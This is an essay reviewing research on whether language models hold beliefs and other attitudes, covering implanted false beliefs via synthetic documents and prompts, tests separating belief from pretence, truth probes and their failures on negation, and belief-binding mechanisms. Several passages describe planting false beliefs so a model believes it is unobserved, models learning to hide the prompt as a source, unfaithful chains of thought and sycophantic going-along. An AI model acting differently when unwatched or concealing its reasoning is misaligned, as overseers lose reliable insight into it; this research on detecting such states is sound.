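*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines the stated probability at which a model begins to act. A model told to act whenever the probability of something is above 0.30 should start acting when its own stated probability passes 0.30. The researchers estimated the actual threshold from the model's choices, using different wordings of the same decision. Weaker models had different thresholds for different wordings, but their choices still varied systematically, as if they had degrees of belief. The study therefore suggests that these models do have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. On this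 view, a model that writes "0.30" is converting something less exact into a number, and its choices need not depend on that number.

The wording can also affect a choice without affecting the belief. According to the study, a model that acts differently when a decision is worded as a bet might be avoiding risk. A person may likewise refuse to bet on something she is sure of.

These experiments concern stated beliefs. The instructions largely determine the model's goal, so its choices are weak evidence of what it wants. To test a stated hope in the same way, an experimenter could ask one copy of the event organiser how much of its budget it would pay to make the speaker's attendance more likely, and offer another copy the chance to pay. If the first copy answers 40 and the second won't pay 5, the stated preference doesn't guide the choice. If the second will also pay 40, the model may still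 want only to do its job well, which would be a desire about the event and only indirectly about the speaker.

### Teaching a model something false

Someone who pretends that p and someone who believes that p have different attitudes to the same content. The pretender can say everything the believer says, so we can't tell them apart by their words alone. Researchers have met this problem when trying to make models believe falsehoods. They try this partly because a model that falsely believes nobody is testing it may reveal how it would ordinarily behave.

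In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false claim in a model, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They put the claim in the prompt, directly edited weights that store the relevant fact, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents included news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. They then measured what they call *belief depth*, which covers how widely the model applies the claim, how well the claim survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents things it already knew.

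To see how widely the model would apply the cake claim, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget task doesn't mention baking temperatures, but they affect the answer because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The prompted models and the models trained on documents used the implanted claims in tasks like these, but the edited models mostly did not.

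Researchers challenged models that had been given a false claim through prompting or through training on documents. In one test, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should say what it really believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference. One model's reasoning mentioned the common advice of 350 °F, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

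The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as a mistake when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* would make this a borderline case of believing the claim, since the model relies on the claim in one setting and denies it in another.

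Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the marked part before each document. They then tested it on claims it had never seen, and counted an answer as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

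This comes close to building the belief box that representationalists imagine. The sentence in the marked place supplies the content, and training determines how the model treats any sentence placed there. The effect carried over to sentences that weren't used in training. When users pushed back, however, it was weaker than the effect of ordinary training on documents about a single claim. The result also leaves open whether the model believes the sentences in the marked place or is only playing a part.

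### Telling a believer from an actor

An experimenter could tell an unaltered model to pretend that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F and to answer every question accordingly. A capable model might program the oven, write the safety rules and estimate the budget as a believer would. If it scored as highly as the trained model, the score would not measure belief.

If nobody has told a model in ordinary use to pretend, its answers to plain questions may be good evidence of what it believes. The possibility of faking doesn't make these measures useless, just as doctors still use thermometers even though a child can fake a fever. The evidence is weaker for an implanted belief, because researchers choose the training method that produces the highest scores and could unintentionally select one that teaches pretence. A model may also treat a flatly implausible statement in its prompt as an invitation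 to play along.

One of several proposed remedies is to discount any answer that cites the prompt as its source, as Sutradhar and Roger do. This catches role-play that openly cites the prompt, but it also discounts sincere statements of belief. A traveller who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" normally believes that it does. Before training, their model's answers nearly always cited the prompt when they agreed with a claim, so part of the rise to 0.86 shows only that the answers had stopped citing it.

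They then rewarded the model for acting on claims without naming the source. The rate rose further, but they acknowledge that training against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. The model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source. When they say that a model "believes" a claim, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

Challenging the model is a better remedy, though stubbornness isn't a sign of belief, since reasonable believers change their minds when they hear good arguments and an actor with firm instructions may stay in her role even when asked what she really believes. Experimenters could challenge both the implanted claim and an equally plausible claim that the model learned in the ordinary way, using arguments of the same strength, and compare how often it gives up each. Sturgeon and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that models playing historical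 figures defended period falsehoods much less often than truths. If a model gave up both claims equally often, that would fit belief, but it would also fit an actor who knows how a believer would respond.

Another approach is to give the model a reason to stop pretending. Someone who is only pretending that a mushroom is edible will stop before she feeds it to a guest. Developers train models to avoid harm, so experimenters could likewise test a false claim that would lead the model to give dangerous advice. If the model drops the claim when a user seems about to act on it, it was probably pretending. However, a model that had come to half-believe the claim might also refuse to give the advice, as a person who is fairly sure that a mushroom is edible might still not serve it. If the model keeps the claim, the experimenters learn less, because some models will stay in a role even when the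 result would be harmful.

The penalty for relying on a false claim need not involve danger. The event organiser could have a budget that it loses if it relies on the claim, and free access to a source that would correct it. A model that was only pretending to believe the claim might quietly consult the source before spending anything, while a model that believed it would see no need to, unless it checks everything. The experimenters would therefore have to find out how often the model checks things it already knows. The source would also have to be new to the model, so that consulting it couldn't be part of the role.

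The remaining remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. Sutradhar and Roger argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a claim or has learned to follow it, so they check whether words such as "false" and "wrong" are active in the model while it answers. But their absence wouldn't establish belief, since an actor absorbed in her part needn't be thinking that each line is false. Slocum and colleagues could often distinguish implanted claims from real knowledge by the model's internal activity, but they warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims, since the training documents may leave traces unrelated to truth. Keeling and Street add that a probe of internal states might predict which propositions are true by detecting the model's desires about them, if the strength of those desires happens to correlate with truth.

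Nearly all of this work tests whether a model believes a claim or merely goes along with it. Slocum and colleagues note that they implanted isolated factual beliefs and not beliefs about values. Their method could be extended to other attitudes. One set of documents could presuppose that a new kind of oven is safe, a second could treat its safety as an open question, and a third could also leave the question open but describe the benefits if the oven were safe. Researchers could then train one model on each set and run the crossed test on all three, using tasks that none of the documents mention. The third model is the least likely to acquire the intended attitude. It might learn that people hope the oven is safe, and say so when asked, without ever doing anything to make it safer.

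## Evidence from the model's internal activity

The experimenters couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether a single state led the event organiser both to write "I doubt" and to make the phone call. With a language model, they can look for such a state directly, because software can record every activation and change any of them during a run.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations at its last token in one layer. Each statement then has a list of numbers *h* and a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define a linear probe as

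P(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *μ* is the average of *h* over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit the labels. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with *μ* = (1, 1) and *w* = (2, −1). A statement with *h* = (2, 0.5) differs from the average by (1, −0.5), which gives a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92 that the statement is true. A statement with *h* = (0.5, 1.5) gives a total of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. The weights therefore define a *truth direction*, and the probe classifies a statement as true when its activations lie far enough in that direction.

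Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks every false statement above every true one.

A probe might learn to tell true statements from false ones without relying on anything the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the probes' success depended on something the model had learned.

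### Information and use

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to determine what a state represents. According to *information* principles, this depends on what the state correlates with, while according to *use* principles, it depends on what the state leads the system to do. A probe provides evidence of information, but researchers have to intervene on the model to get evidence of use. They did this with the Othello model by altering its activations, and its moves changed accordingly.

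Probes of a model's internal activity can detect a distinction that the model's answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open models before and after posttraining. In every model, probes could distinguish true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but before posttraining, several models' answers didn't reflect the difference. Posttraining corrected those answers. On another task, probes could distinguish German texts written by a person from those written by an AI system, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order.

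Laubrock located the repair using *activation patching*, which copies activations from one version of a model into another at chosen words. By the middle layers, the repair was in the activations at the words after the statement, where the model processes the question. The statement's own activations contributed in earlier layers, strongly in one of the four models Laubrock traced.

How a model uses an internal state matters even more for identifying hopes than for identifying beliefs. If a model has mostly true beliefs about Martian ice, some of its states should correlate with where the ice is. Its hopes about the ice needn't correlate with anything on Mars, so an investigator would have to identify them mainly by what they make the model do.

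### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, what we decode should mostly be true.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, should extend to combinations such as "p and q", and should stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
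- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation in deciding what to output.

Accuracy is one of the criteria because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. But researchers can measure it only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. On a list of capital cities, a probe that detects truth would get the same score as one that detects whether a statement is easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

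Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. But coherence alone is too weak a standard, because a representation that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want a representation to meet all four standards.

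The standards of uniformity and use apply to hope with little change, but accuracy does not, since a representation that was active only for true propositions would be a poor candidate for hope. Coherence would need a different form. A credence of 0.7 in p requires a credence of 0.3 in not-p, but the strength of a hope that p does not determine the strength of a hope that not-p. The common analysis of hope would also add a standard, that the representation should disappear when the model becomes certain that p is true or certain that it is false.

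### Probes that fail on "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein draw partly on their earlier tests of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of them negated. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated statements were added, even if the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method that selected for coherence instead of accuracy was also unreliable on negated statements.

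Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failure to generalize more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, their standard for success was low, because they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

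Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they classified the true ones as false and the false ones as true. In the middle layers, these probes classified both kinds of sentence correctly.

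The reversal makes sense if the early layers mainly register whether the city and the country go together.

| Sentence | True? | Do the two places go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

A probe trained on the first two sentences can't distinguish whether a sentence is true from whether its terms go together. A probe that detects only whether terms go together gets both of the last two sentences wrong. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the stable one accounted for more in later layers. Bao and colleagues took readings from Llama-3.1-8B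 at layer 12, so the choice of layer may partly explain the partial failure.

Work since 2025 has partly fixed the problems with truth probes, but they still fall short on uniformity. Poulis and colleagues found them reliable mainly for recalled facts, and not for statements that require several steps of arithmetic or counting.

Even a probe that handles negation perfectly might not detect belief. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and others in which adding a premise before a statement could change how the probe classified it. If a user writes "Suppose that Paris is in Australia", a probe may then classify "Paris is in the southern hemisphere" as true. The probe would be detecting what follows from the text, which a model could represent without believing it.

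Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction changes when the prompt includes an instruction to assess whether a statement is correct. The instruction changes both the model's input and the answer it is about to give, and either could shift the activations. The change in direction therefore may not reflect a difference between understanding a sentence and judging it.

### Chalmers's thought log

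Chalmers wants more than a truth probe. He sets researchers the long-term challenge of *thought logging*, which means building a system that records another system's most important propositional attitudes as they occur. For the rover, part of a log might read:

- Goal: I find ice.
- Judgement (credence 0.3): there is ice at the north pole.
- Goal: I drill at the north pole.

Each entry in the log records an attitude, a proposition and sometimes a degree. A fuller log would also link each entry to the system's reasons for it and to the mechanism behind it. Chalmers reviews four current methods to see how close they come to producing such a log.

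Researchers use *causal tracing* to find where a model stores a fact. They run "The Eiffel Tower is in", then corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They restore the original activations a few at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. They used this method to find the middle layer that they later edited to make the model place the tower in Rome. The method relies almost entirely on how the model uses its activations. It tests one chosen fact at a time, and it can give separate results for "cheese" and "fromage", as if it were finding words rather than concepts.

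Chalmers objects that causal tracing has been used to find only belief or knowledge, not other attitudes. He suggests extending it to outputs such as "My goal is that...". But tracing what produces that sentence would reveal the source of a self-report, and that source might not be a goal.

*Probing* can find whole propositions, such as that a key is in a chest in a small text world, but training a probe requires correct labels. Researchers can take labels for belief-like states from the facts of that world. To label goals and hopes, they would need to know independently what the model wants, and Chalmers doesn't see an obvious way to find out. The crossed test with the event organiser could supply provisional labels, since the model's behaviour would suggest which conversations involved hope and which involved doubt.

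A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that re-encodes a model's activations so that only a few units are active at once. The largest one Anthropic's researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Researchers don't have to list the features in advance, which makes the method better suited to a log.

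Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Many of these may correspond to concepts and some perhaps to whole propositions, but no autoencoder could have a unit for every proposition. Chalmers thinks some units might mark attitudes such as uncertainty, but he finds no clear evidence of this in published work. Such cases are hard to interpret. A unit for sycophancy, for example, might represent the concept of sycophancy, or it might be active because the model is flattering someone. A unit for doubt would be ambiguous in the same way.

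*Chains of thought* are the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They consist of propositions in ordinary language and can mention goals and probabilities, so Chalmers's complaint about missing attitudes mostly doesn't apply to them. He objects instead that, like other self-reports, they are often unfaithful to the process that produced the answer and leave much of it out.

### Attitudes as directions

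If doubt had its own direction in the activations, a probe for it could fill in the first part of each log entry. The simplest way this could work is by addition, with a state made up of a content vector plus an attitude vector. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that each vector has two entries:

- that there are Martians: (4, 1)
- that it will rain: (1, 3)
- affirming: (1, 0)
- doubting: (0, 2)
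- hoping: (2, 1)

Adding them gives four states.

| | Affirming | Doubting |
|---|---|---|
| That there are Martians | (5, 1) | (4, 3) |
| That it will rain | (2, 3) | (1, 5) |

The shift from affirming to doubting is (−1, 2) in both rows. An investigator could measure the shift on Martians, add it to the state for affirming that it will rain, and predict (1, 5) before ever observing the model doubt that it will rain. With real activations, she would average the shift over many contents and test it on new ones. One possible score is

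1 − |observed − predicted|² / |observed − affirming|²,

where each term is the squared distance between two states. Perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no change at all scores 0. If the observed state were (1, 4) instead of (1, 5), the score would be 0.5.

A high score would support the claim that the model realises attitude and content separately, but it wouldn't show that the attitude is doubt. The shift might reflect only a change of tone or a representation of someone else's doubt, so the investigator would need the same controls as an experimenter who injects a pattern for doubt.

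### Which attitude goes with which content

Simple addition breaks down when a model has two attitudes at once. Suppose it doubts that there are Martians and hopes that it will rain. If everything went into a single state, the total would be

(4, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 3) + (2, 1) = (7, 7).

A model that hopes that there are Martians and doubts that it will rain has the same four vectors as the first model, so its total is also (7, 7). But the first model might check reports of Martians and water its garden less, while the second might do the reverse, so something has to *bind* each attitude to its content.

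A network could do this by multiplication. Multiplying each entry of an attitude vector by each entry of a content vector gives a small grid of numbers, and adding the grids for the two pairs gives different totals:

- doubting Martians and hoping for rain: [2, 6; 9, 5]
- hoping for Martians and doubting rain: [8, 2; 6, 7]

The shift from affirming to doubting now depends on the content. It is [−4, −1; 8, 2] for Martians and [−1, −3; 2, 6] for rain, where the semicolon separates the rows of the grid. A network that bound attitudes in this way could fail the test on new contents even if it treated doubt the same way in every case. A low score would therefore be evidence against addition, but not against a general state of doubt.

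A model could also keep the pairs apart by storing them at different tokens and tagging what belongs together. Chalmers describes research by Feng and Steinhardt that supports something like this for names and places. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy, the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in a *binding subspace*, a small set of directions that marks them as a pair. Feng and others then used three probes to read propositions from a small text world. One found the names, another found the countries, and the third used the binding subspace to match them.

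Tags can't show which attitude goes with which content if the model adds all the vectors together. If doubting and Martians both carry tag 1, while hoping and rain both carry tag 2, the sum contains two copies of each tag and stays the same when the attitudes are swapped. The tags work only while the vectors stay at separate tokens, where a later step can match them. An investigator who averages activations over a whole conversation could therefore destroy the evidence of which content the model doubts.

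Feng's method recovers who lives where, which is part of a content. To recover attitudes the same way, researchers would need a probe for attitudes as well as one for contents, and would have to check that swapping the tags makes the model doubt what it previously hoped for.

### Decoding a character's beliefs

The closest research so far concerns how models represent other people's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes to predict whether Noor would believe the statement and whether an all-knowing spectator would.

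Researchers probed the *attention heads* of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads could predict what the spectator would believe. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some heads carried information about both beliefs, so a probe could predict whether Noor and the spectator agreed.

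The researchers then pushed the activations in a direction that marked a statement as believed by the character but not by the spectator. Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.66 on questions about characters with false beliefs and fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on questions about true beliefs. The share of stories that it got right in both versions rose from 0.31 to 0.58. Pushing the activations in random directions had almost no effect.

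The result was weaker for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.74, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 0.73 to 0.63, and the share it got right in both versions rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. The push seems to have made the model more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, but not much more accurate at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones.

The model represents what Noor believes. Zhu and colleagues treat the spectator's belief as the model's own, but they label it according to what is true in the story. A model can keep track of the almond milk in Noor's pitcher without believing that Noor or her pitcher exists. The intervention shows that this information affects answers about characters, but it doesn't establish whether the model has a belief of its own.

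### "Anna believes the cup is blue"

A probe for a character's beliefs doesn't show how the model keeps them separate from the facts of the story. Suppose a text reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model that correctly answers both what colour Anna believes the cup is and what colour it really is has solved a binding problem. It has to link one colour to Anna's belief and the other to reality, because swapping the colours reverses both answers while leaving the same words in the text.

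A model could store "blue" with a tag marking it as Anna's belief, or it could store "blue" and "red" in a neutral form and use a separate mechanism to select the one that a question asks for. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested these possibilities mainly in Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They searched for a small subspace of the activations where copying in the values from a run with another colour changed the answer to that colour.

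Steele and colleagues trained a subspace only on questions about Anna's belief, and it also controlled answers about the real cup. Averaged over both directions of transfer, a subspace's effect on the other kind of question was 0.95 of its effect on its own kind in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral and 0.87 in OLMo. A random subspace scored about 0.03. The researchers conclude that the subspace is a neutral "value slot", which holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

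They found the selection at the end of the question and inserted a component there from a text about somebody's belief about a different object in a different colour. In every test, a question that would normally get the real colour of the cup then got the colour that Anna believed it to be. If the component had encoded a colour, the model should have answered with the colour from the other text, but it never did. A matching component for reality had the opposite effect.

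The two components, which Steele and colleagues call *routers*, are largely separate. In every model, using the wrong router produced at most 0.28 of the right one's effect, just under the limit of 0.30 that they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. Removing the belief router from an otherwise normal run of OLMo reduced its accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy about the real colour from 100% to 2%. Removing the wrong router or a random component made almost no difference. These results make it less likely that the search found a subspace that can control the model's answers but that the model doesn't normally use.

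A probe alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe of the activations at the colour word distinguished colours that came from the clause about Anna from those that came from the clause about reality, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. But the part of the state that controlled the colour in the answer didn't depend on this information. The information may still help the router find the right word. Steele and colleagues haven't yet traced how the router does this, so how the model binds the colour to Anna remains partly unexplained.

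The model can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but missed a later coat of red, the model answers that Anna believes the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter a character had seen, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. This work builds on *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which describes how a model goes back to what a character observed and binds the character, the object and its state. Beliefs that the model infers play much the same role as those that the text states.

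There is good evidence that the content and attitude of Anna's belief are realised separately. One part of the model's state supplies the colour, and another determines whether the answer concerns her belief or the world. This resembles the belief box and its cards, except that the model sorts the cards when it reads a question, not when it stores them.

But the belief in these texts is Anna's, and "reality" is only what the text says is so. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states counts as one of the model's own beliefs. They also compare belief only with reality. A natural next text to try would be "Anna hopes the cup is blue. She believes it is red." If the same slot held both colours and a third router selected the hoped-for one, the model would have a general way of representing attitudes to a content. Researchers could also test whether the model treats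 its own attitudes in the same way. They could tell it the cup's real colour, ask it to suppose another, and see whether a similar router determines which colour it relies on when it orders matching saucers.

### Competing answers in the model's own reasoning

Noor and Anna are characters, whereas *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines answers that a model gives for itself. The study, whose test of introspection Singh and colleagues criticised, also measured how competing answers affect a model's reasoning. For example, the prompt might say that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked, when the model had learned that he worked in Paris.

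The researchers took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they scored that activation 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They defined the *belief dominance* of an answer *b* as its average score over the reasoning *g*:

BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| × L)) × Σ score(*h*, *b*),

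where |*g*| is the number of steps, L the number of layers, and the sum runs over every activation *h*. They then subtracted the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one. A positive difference means that the true answer was easier to decode. The medians for factual questions were as follows.

| What the prompt added | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
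| The false answer, mentioned neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Stating the false answer as fact affected the measure much more than mentioning it did, so the measure depends on more than which words are in the prompt. It also changed with the reliability of the source, as a credence should, though only slightly in Llama.

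To test whether the model used the information they could decode, the researchers took activations from which they could decode only the answer it hadn't chosen, and added them repeatedly while it reasoned. On factual questions, this shifted the gap between the two answers' scores the intended way, just before the final answer, in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the push. Chance would be 50%. A small shift counted even if the model still gave the same answer, so these figures don't measure how often the push changed the answer.

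This comes closer to showing an attitude the model holds than the research on Noor and Anna does, because the answer is the model's own. But the measure detects *London*, a concept, rather than the proposition that Auriol worked there. A model might represent London prominently because it believes the claim, is arguing against it, or has agreed to go along with the user. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the reasoning to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but this would not remove the effect of going along with the user.

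The last row of the table suggests that going along with the user affects the measure. An instruction to treat the user as authoritative specifies whose answer to give but provides little evidence about where Auriol worked. Yet in both models it lowered the difference more than a reliable source did. The measure may therefore track the answer a model is preparing to give more closely than it tracks how likely the model judges that answer to be true.

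The researchers could check this by keeping the answer the same and varying the attitude. In one set of conversations they would give the model good evidence that Auriol worked in London, and in another they would ask it to defend that claim in a debate. Both should make London dominant. They could then ask the model to book a guide for a tour of the places where Auriol really worked, and look for a difference in its activations that predicts which city it books when asked about new people and cities.
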